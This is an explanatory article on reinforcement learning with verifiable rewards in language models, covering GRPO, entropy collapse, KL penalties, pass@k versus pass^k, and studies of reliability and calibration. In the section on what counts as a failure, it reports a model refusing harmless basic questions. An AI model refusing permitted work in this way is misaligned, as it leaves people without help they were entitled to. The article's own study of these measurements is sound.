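# Reasoning flexibility and output robustness in language models trained by reinforcement learning

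## What do flexible reasoning and robust output mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with a definite right answer, usually after the model has learned to write fluent text.

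In most cases the grading program marks only the final answer. A model can use algebra or trial and error, write ten lines or ten thousand, and reason in English or a mixture of languages, and it earns the same mark if the final answer is right. Researchers disagree about how this freedom affects the reliability of the results. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "flexible" refers to at least two different abilities here and "robust" to at least four.

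### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. A model viewed as a probability distribution over replies to a given prompt is called a *policy*, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same model can give different replies to the same prompt.

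A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt at a prompt. In a reasoning model, it contains a *reasoning trace*, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer, followed by the answer.

The *verifier* is the program that marks the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, defines the verifier as a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. For school mathematics, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer. For programming problems, it can run the code against test cases. A verifier can also mark whether a response follows instructions, if somebody has written the check. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* included a writing constraint that a short program could check.

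The Chinese company DeepSeek went furthest in letting the model choose how to reason. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from its base model (the model before reinforcement learning), without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for following a simple layout, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The company hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

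### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such algorithm needs a baseline, since a reward of 1 means little unless we know whether the question was easy. The older standard method trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) points out that this cancels out the question's difficulty, because every rollout in the group answers the same question.

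The score of a rollout relative to its group is its *advantage*. For rollout i with reward r_i,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 looks like this:

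| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all 8 attempts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. Implementations guard against the division of zero by zero in these cases. A single success on a hard question gets a large positive advantage. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Some recent recipes drop the division, including the one in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems. Without the division, the advantages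 in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

The update comes next. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the policy now and its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. It then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over the tokens and the group, minus a penalty that comes up below. The clip works as a leash. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.30 in a successful rollout can gain from the update until it reaches 0.36, and beyond that the objective offers no further gain. After the update the new policy produces the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

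Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. Two correct attempts that use entirely different methods both get +1.73 on every token, including those in any pointless detour. A wrong attempt with nine sound lines and one mistake gets −0.58 on every token. The formula does not directly encourage the model to keep using both methods, or to keep its trace short or readable.

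### Policy entropy and the KL penalty

Two quantities turn up in nearly every study of RLVR. *Policy entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At step t, after prompt x and the tokens written so far,

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over all tokens a in the vocabulary. The entropy of the policy as a whole is the average of H_t over the tokens of a reply, and then over replies and prompts, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice that falls 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.056.

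Reward training tends to lower entropy because raising the probability of the tokens in successful rollouts lowers the probability of the rest. In extreme cases entropy falls nearly to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Researchers haven't settled whether lower entropy in itself helps or hurts performance, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) lists earlier findings that point both ways. Other kinds of training can also lower entropy. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that have only been pretrained generally have higher entropy than the instruction-tuned versions from the same family.

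Entropy also does not distinguish variety in method from variety in wording. It is averaged over tokens, so a model that always uses the same method but words it differently each time can have higher entropy than one that alternates between two methods in fixed phrases.

The *KL penalty* is a cost for moving away from a reference model, typically the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

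$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on replies that the reference model rarely gave. The full objective is the reward minus β times the KL term, so β sets how strongly the trained policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

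The policy that maximizes this objective is the reference policy with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference towards high reward. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time, solves it by trial and error 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a failure gets 0, and β = 0.5, the probability of each correct route is multiplied by about 7.4. After rescaling, the model uses algebra 57% of the time, uses trial and error 14% of the time, and fails 29% of the time. Accuracy has risen from 25% to 71%, and algebra is still four times as common as trial and error. So in principle, reward training can make answers much more reliable without reducing the relative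 variety of correct approaches. With β = 0, the objective no longer determines the ratio between the two routes, because using either one alone or any mixture of them gives the same reward.

In practice, training works from finite samples and may stop far from this optimum. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to a fixed reference. Researchers do not agree on how strong the penalty should be. In *Tulu 3*, models trained with a lower β drifted further, and the drift usually went with lower average scores across all benchmarks. *Aryabhata 2* uses no penalty because a second model did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward was sparse and came only at the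 end, though this was in networks trained from scratch, with a recent snapshot of the policy as the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, which is probably the safest position for now.

### Two senses of flexibility

One sense of reasoning flexibility is *route variety*, the ability to reach the same answer in several ways. A model with route variety can try another method when its usual one fails. The trial-and-error solutions in the example above count as route variety, even though they make up only a fifth of the successes.

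In the other sense, *fit to the request*, the model adapts its route and style to the problem and to what the user asked for. A teacher may want a proof without calculus, or an accountant a calculation in a prescribed order. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) calls this reasoning control and takes it as its central aim. It also shows how the two abilities can conflict. Training a model on one complete, compliant trace per problem teaches the requested procedure, but it treats one continuation as correct where many would do, which can narrow the model's reasoning unnecessarily.

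A model can have either ability without the other. One model may vary its methods widely by picking one at random each time, but still use calculus when told not to. Another may follow every procedure it is given, but always use the same method when given none.

### Four senses of robustness

Output robustness also needs dividing up:

- *Rerun stability*: the same prompt, run again, gives the same correct result. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is one way to express it.
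- *Prompt stability*: an equivalent prompt gives the same correct result. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action.
- *Obedience to unscored constraints*: the output respects instructions and limits that played no part in the training reward, such as a word limit or a ban on touching certain files.
- *Resistance to hostile input*: the output stays acceptable when somebody writes the prompt, or a document the model will read, in order to make it misbehave.

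The terms used in the literature do not match this list. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. It calls stability across reruns "consistency" and uses "robustness" only for stability under changed prompts, changed environments and technical faults. It treats compliance with constraints as part of "safety" and does not cover deliberate attacks. It also measures "predictability", meaning whether a system's stated confidence tells users when it is likely to fail. Predictability is worth keeping separate from stability because an unstable model that reliably flags its doubtful answers can be more useful than a more stable one that never does.

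Their consistency score covers the path as well as the outcome, so an agent that completes a task by different sequences of actions loses points even if it succeeds every time. They justify this by the needs of auditing, and concede that it may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. The choice makes sense for auditing, but it defines varied routes as unreliable, and so rules out without an experiment that varied reasoning can lead to dependable answers. It seems better to require consistency only of the outcome and let the route vary unless the user has asked for a particular one.

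### Better in one sense, worse in another

A user might ask a language model, "My pancake recipe takes 300 grams of flour for four people. How much for ten? One sentence please, it's going on a card." The answer is 750 grams. The model can calculate this by multiplying 75 grams per person by ten, or by doubling the recipe and adding half of the original amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 750 in 14 of 20 runs, uses both routes, and keeps to one sentence in 19 runs. Its developers then train it with a verifier that compares the final number with the stored answer. Afterwards it answers 750 in all 20 runs, always by calculating the amount per person, and in 12 of them it adds a heading, a calculation and a check. Rerun stability has improved, which is the only change an accuracy chart would show. The model no longer varies its route, and it follows the unscored one-sentence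 limit much less often. The cook, who wanted a line for a card, may reasonably find the model harder to rely on.

Something like this happened with R1-Zero. As its accuracy climbed, its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which its reward did not penalize. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests.

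The final 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* shows a milder form of the same split. RLVR raised its score from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, a test of checkable writing instructions. The reward covered instructions of that kind but not safety, and the model's average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These changes are small, and the drop in safety could be noise.

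### The puzzle

Reward training concentrates a model's outputs, which should make them predictable. *DeepSeekMath* reports a gain in rerun stability on mathematics problems that supports this. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the output distribution "more robust", mostly by making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

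Other studies, however, find that models become less dependable. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between reasoning ability and instruction following in reasoning models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) gathers evidence of overconfidence, weaker instruction following and greater exposure to attack. In its test of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained by reinforcement learning, left 63. Users who treat "I don't know" as a warning would therefore see that warning far less often with the reasoning model. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% for the first model and 17.1% for the reasoning model.

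That result can't be blamed on reinforcement learning alone, since a sibling model trained only to imitate reasoning traces left 76 questions unanswered. In the larger pair from the same test, DeepSeek-R1 also attempted far more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but its accuracy on the shared questions was higher (34.6% compared with 27.5%) and its confidence matched its results better. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

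Strictly speaking, the two sets of findings do not contradict each other. Entropy measures the spread of replies to a single prompt, but a user writes many different prompts and wants to predict the reply to each. A policy could cancel the account with 99% probability when a customer writes "cancel my subscription", but offer a discount instead with 99% probability when the customer writes "end my plan". Its entropy would be close to zero on both requests, yet a customer who had tried only one could not predict the reply to the other.

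## How can flexibility and reliability be measured?

If a test contained both cancellation requests, that policy would score about 50%, and so would one that tossed a coin for each request. Many published evaluations of language models report only an average, which does not distinguish the two policies.

### Two models with 70% accuracy

Two models can both have an accuracy of 70% on a test, even though one solves the same 70% of the tasks every time and the other solves each task 70% of the time. Running each task more than once shows the difference.

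The difference shows up in *pass@k*, which requires only one success in k attempts, and *pass^k*, which requires k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and a model's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, B scores 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 on pass@5 and 0.7⁵ = 0.168 on pass^5. A scores 0.70 on both, because repeating a task never changes its result.

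Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, also use a measure called *outcome consistency*:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the success rate on task t. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the model succeeds half of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
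| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The better model depends on the use. If a program can check each attempt, as unit tests can for code, B is better because five attempts will almost always include a good one. If every output goes straight to a customer, B will fail three customers in ten, and nobody can predict which ones. A fails on the same tasks each time, so its operator can find those tasks and send them to a person.

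Suppose that training turned B into A. Accuracy would stay at 70%, while pass^5 would rise from 0.168 to 0.70 and pass@5 would fall from 0.998 to 0.70. The model would be much more consistent but could no longer solve three in ten tasks, and neither change would appear in its accuracy. Real training usually raises accuracy as well, which makes the other two changes harder to spot.

Studies of RLVR often use pass@k as a proxy for flexibility, but it is a rough one because it depends on how often attempts succeed, not on which methods they use. A model that always used algebra and failed in 30% of its runs would have a pass@5 of 0.998, the same as a model that switched between four methods with the same failure rate. Measuring the variety of methods requires comparing the attempts themselves.

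In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate the scores from n sampled attempts, of which c succeed. They count how many of the possible sets of k attempts contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With five successes in six attempts, single-try accuracy is 0.83 and pass@4 is 1, but pass^4 is only 5/15, or 0.33.

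Outcome consistency scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so a model with a 10% chance of solving each task scores 0.64, four times as much as B. The estimate is also too high when there are few runs, because their outcomes can agree by chance. With five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, B's expected score would rise from 0.16 to about 0.33. Two models' consistency scores are therefore hard to compare unless their accuracy and number of runs are similar.

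### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs |
| | Action mix | The proportions of each kind of action across runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions across runs |
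| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed or reformatted data, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and confidence on failures |
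| | Brier score | Stated confidence and the result of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm | Severity of the rule-breaking that did occur |

The two metrics for actions come closest to measuring route variety, with lower scores indicating more variety. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) searches the web, reads a file and then calculates. On the next run it reads the file, searches and calculates. The mix of actions is identical, so the agent scores 1 for action mix. For action order, Rabanser and colleagues count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the sequence length and subtract the result from 1. Two edits over three actions give a score of 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Neither metric would detect two different proofs inside a single reasoning trace, because both count only the agent's actions. Rabanser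 and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing consistency in training may conflict with the exploration a model needs to discover new strategies.

Each robustness metric is a ratio of two accuracies, capped at 1. A model that solves 80 tasks as originally worded and 72 after paraphrasing scores 0.9 for prompt robustness. But a model scores 1 if, after paraphrasing, it fails ten tasks it had solved and solves ten it had failed, so the ratio can miss changes in individual answers.

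The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Excluding it seems right, and the same worry applies, to a lesser degree, to averaging the other three.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

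$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell successes from failures. It can be measured as the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A model that assigns confidence at random scores about one half.

Model B shows why both are needed. Before starting any task, the most accurate confidence it can give is 70%. That is perfectly calibrated, but because it is the same for every task, it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model A could in principle give 100% for the tasks it solves and 0% for the rest, which would be perfect on both counts. The *Brier score* combines the two by squaring the difference between confidence and result. Subtracting the average from 1, as Rabanser and colleagues do, gives A a score of 1 and B a score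 of 0.79. If B gave 95% confidence every time, its score would drop to 0.73.

Tu and colleagues report calibration errors for the factual questions that reasoning models seldom declined to answer. They computed ECE only on questions that both models in a pair had attempted, so a model could not look better by skipping the hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.317, compared with 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3. At 32 billion parameters, the Qwen model and the reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning had similar errors, at 0.591 and 0.600. At 14 billion, the reasoning model was worse, at 0.684 compared with 0.598. A 14-billion-parameter sibling trained only to imitate reasoning traces was about as bad, at 0.692. These results don't show that reinforcement learning generally harms calibration. All of the errors are large, though. An error of 0.6 means that confidence and accuracy were 60 percentage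 points apart on average.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues used GAIA and τ-bench to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The errors had distorted calibration as well as accuracy, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved noticeably after the faulty tasks were removed.

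Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction, using the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. They injected faults, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate limits, into 20% of tool calls. They also changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

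Reliability improved slightly over 24 months of model releases, mostly on τ-bench. The gain was barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Results also varied considerably between metrics. Most models handled faults and reformatted data well, but some still had trouble with paraphrases, especially on GAIA. Calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination, which measures how well that confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

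Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ because these models have several ways to solve a task. If so, this would be fairly direct evidence that flexible reasoning reduces repeatability. Another possible explanation is that weaker models fail the same hard tasks every time, which also counts as consistent. Some models did become more consistent on GAIA's harder levels, and the researchers attribute this to consistent failure. A better test would compare models only on tasks that each of them sometimes solves.

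Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. They showed no significant advantage in consistency on τ-bench or in predictability on GAIA. The consistency comparison may have been slightly unfair to them, because the other models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. The reasoning models did not offer that setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Runs can still differ at temperature zero because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its calculations, but the consistency scores cover only part of the variation that a user would see at normal settings.

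### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 short questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within each family, the researchers changed names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, but kept the skill and difficulty the same. The right answer can also change, so the questions are close variants, not paraphrases.

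Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores.

| Model | One try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
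| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Differences that look minor on a single try become large on this score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

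Much of that widening is arithmetic, since one failure is enough to fail the whole family, but its size also depends on how the failures are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of failures had fallen at random, it would have succeeded on all 16 attempts only about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because its failures cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, as Model A's do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to Model B, scoring 31 points higher when one success in four attempts is enough than when all four must succeed. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model missed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

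Errors of visual perception were more common than errors of reasoning and made up 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. On the strictest measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families without pictures and between 64% and 89% on families with them. Extra reasoning helped mainly on families without pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Two other Gemini models gained nothing overall from more effort.

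The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a calibration panel had failed it, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Human volunteers answered only one question per family, once each, so there is no human figure for all 16 answers. The volunteers got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores.

### What counts as a failure

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had not counted its refusals as failures. They reasoned that a model should not refuse a harmless, basic question. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for their test, but it would be a poor rule for factual questions that a model can't answer.

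Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. In their view, average accuracy measures capability rather than reliability. They count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, but if the model's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, they count declining to answer or passing the case to a person as a success.

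By contrast, a verifier that marks only final answers gives full reward for a right answer reached by bad reasoning and no reward for "I don't know". So a model could become more reliable by the verifier's definition and less reliable by that of Pan and colleagues, and both measurements would be accurate. Their definition may be too strict for many purposes. A cook who needs 750 grams of flour does not much care how the model worked out the amount, although an auditor checking a figure would care about the reasoning.

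### A fair comparison before and after training

The models in the Princeton and Google tests differ in size, data and other respects, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To measure that effect, researchers have to test the same model before and after the training and keep everything else the same.

The easiest mistake is to compare models given different numbers of attempts. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly scores 0.40 on one try and 0.92 on pass@5. If a paper reports pass@5 for the trained model and a single try for the base model, it can show a 52-point gain even if training changed nothing. Tu and colleagues therefore ask for equal numbers of attempts and for a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, k, because one model may lead at k = 1 and the other at k = 100.

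To find out how much such choices matter, they re-tested published RLVR models in a single set-up. Each model made 32 independent attempts at every question, with the same verifier and family of prompts, and its score was the average accuracy of one attempt. All of the tests in this selection are mathematics tests:

| Model | Test | Published score | Re-tested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
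| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

Published scores were often too high, but not always. Tu and colleagues caution that the gaps mix several causes, including different metrics, prompts and test versions. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. The two columns show that published scores depend heavily on the set-up, but both describe the model after training. Measuring how much of each gain from RLVR is real would require re-testing the base models as well.

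A good score may also reflect memory if the model saw the test questions during its earlier training, a problem called contamination. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of a question and had them complete the question and answer it. On MATH-500, an older test, three Qwen models reached the right answer 58% to 60% of the time. On AIME 2025, a newer test, the same models did so 0% to 3.3% of the time. A Llama model scored near zero on both.

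This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of the MATH-500 questions, though not quite as strong as it looks, because AIME questions are much harder and scores would have dropped anyway. The method can also miss questions that a model saw in a different wording. Contamination matters for reliability as well as accuracy. A model that has memorized a question will probably answer it the same way every time, but its answers may become inconsistent when the question changes.

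Then there is luck. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, can end with different scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, works out how many runs a researcher needs for each of two methods to confirm a difference between them. The standard formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

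where Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the z terms set the tolerated risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. With the variation Verma measured, a gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. These numbers correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of a miss. Tu and colleagues set their minimum at three seeds. Three training runs per method would, on the same arithmetic, be enough only for gains of 11 or 12 points.

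*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison than most studies. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with 13 versions of GRPO, using the same 12 seeds for each, and tested every trained model on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science. Plain GRPO improved average accuracy by 7.76 points over the untrained model. Eight of the other versions selected or reweighted the training examples, and none was clearly better than plain GRPO. So the basic gain from reinforcement learning is probably real, but many small improvements on it may be due to chance.

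The choice of benchmarks also affected how the methods ranked. In a separate set of nine runs, Liang and colleagues ranked the methods by all 12 benchmarks, and again by six that were mostly mathematics. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that ranked high in one tended to do slightly worse in the other.

All of this concerns accuracy. Liang and colleagues generated each trained model's answers without random sampling, so their 12 seeds show how much training runs differ, but not how much one trained model's answers vary between attempts. Comparing pass@k and pass^k before and after training would have required several sampled answers to every question from the base model and from each trained model.

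## Does training for reward leave a model with fewer ways to solve a problem?

Several research groups have sampled a base model and its trained version hundreds or thousands of times per question. The trained model usually solves more questions when each model gets one attempt, but with enough attempts the base model usually catches up and often overtakes it. Researchers disagree about what this means, because pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts, can fall even when the trained model solves some new questions, and lucky guesses can raise it.

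### Equal rewards, unequal updates

Without a KL penalty, a model earns the same reward whether it uses one correct method or several. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states this as a theorem. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all correct replies. Any policy that puts all its probability on correct replies reaches the maximum of 1, however it divides the probability among them. A model that always gives the same correct proof and a model that spreads its probability evenly over fifty correct proofs are therefore both optimal, and the objective provides no gradient from one towards the other.

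The training procedure does favor one of them, though. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it by trial and error 30% of the time, and otherwise fails. The network gives each option a score called a logit, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that one step of the basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the logit of option a by

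$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The average reward here is 0.9, so each correct strategy has an advantage of 0.1 and the wrong one has −0.9, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. With η = 1:

| Strategy | Probability | Advantage | Push on logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.600 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
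| Trial and error | 0.300 | +0.10 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| Wrong | 0.100 | −0.90 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

Algebra gets twice the push that trial and error does because the model uses it twice as often. Trial and error loses a little probability even though the update rewarded it, because algebra's larger push gains it more probability than the wrong strategy loses. If we repeat the update in small steps until the model fails only 1% of the time, algebra ends up about four times as common as trial and error.

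The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective would keep their ratio at 2:1. So the narrowing in this example comes from the path training takes and is not needed for higher accuracy.

Sampling adds to the effect. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected growth in the log-ratio of two correct strategies is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so a lead tends to widen. Even a tie doesn't last, because one strategy will turn up more often in some batch by chance. In a small simulation with three correct outputs that started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever output happened to get ahead and settled on it.

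Rare strategies can also be missing from the samples. With 8 rollouts per question, a method that the model uses 1% of the time appears in only 7.7% of groups. In the other groups, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability whenever another correct method gains. Lochab and colleagues describe this loss as irreversible, which is probably too strong for a real language model. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, but a network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so training on other problems could make the method more likely again.

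### The entropy law

The same reasoning explains why entropy falls. To a first approximation, Cui and colleagues find, the entropy change in one update is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Rewarding a choice that is already common lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. In the example above, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A model's more likely answers tend to be its better ones, so the covariance is usually positive. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell.

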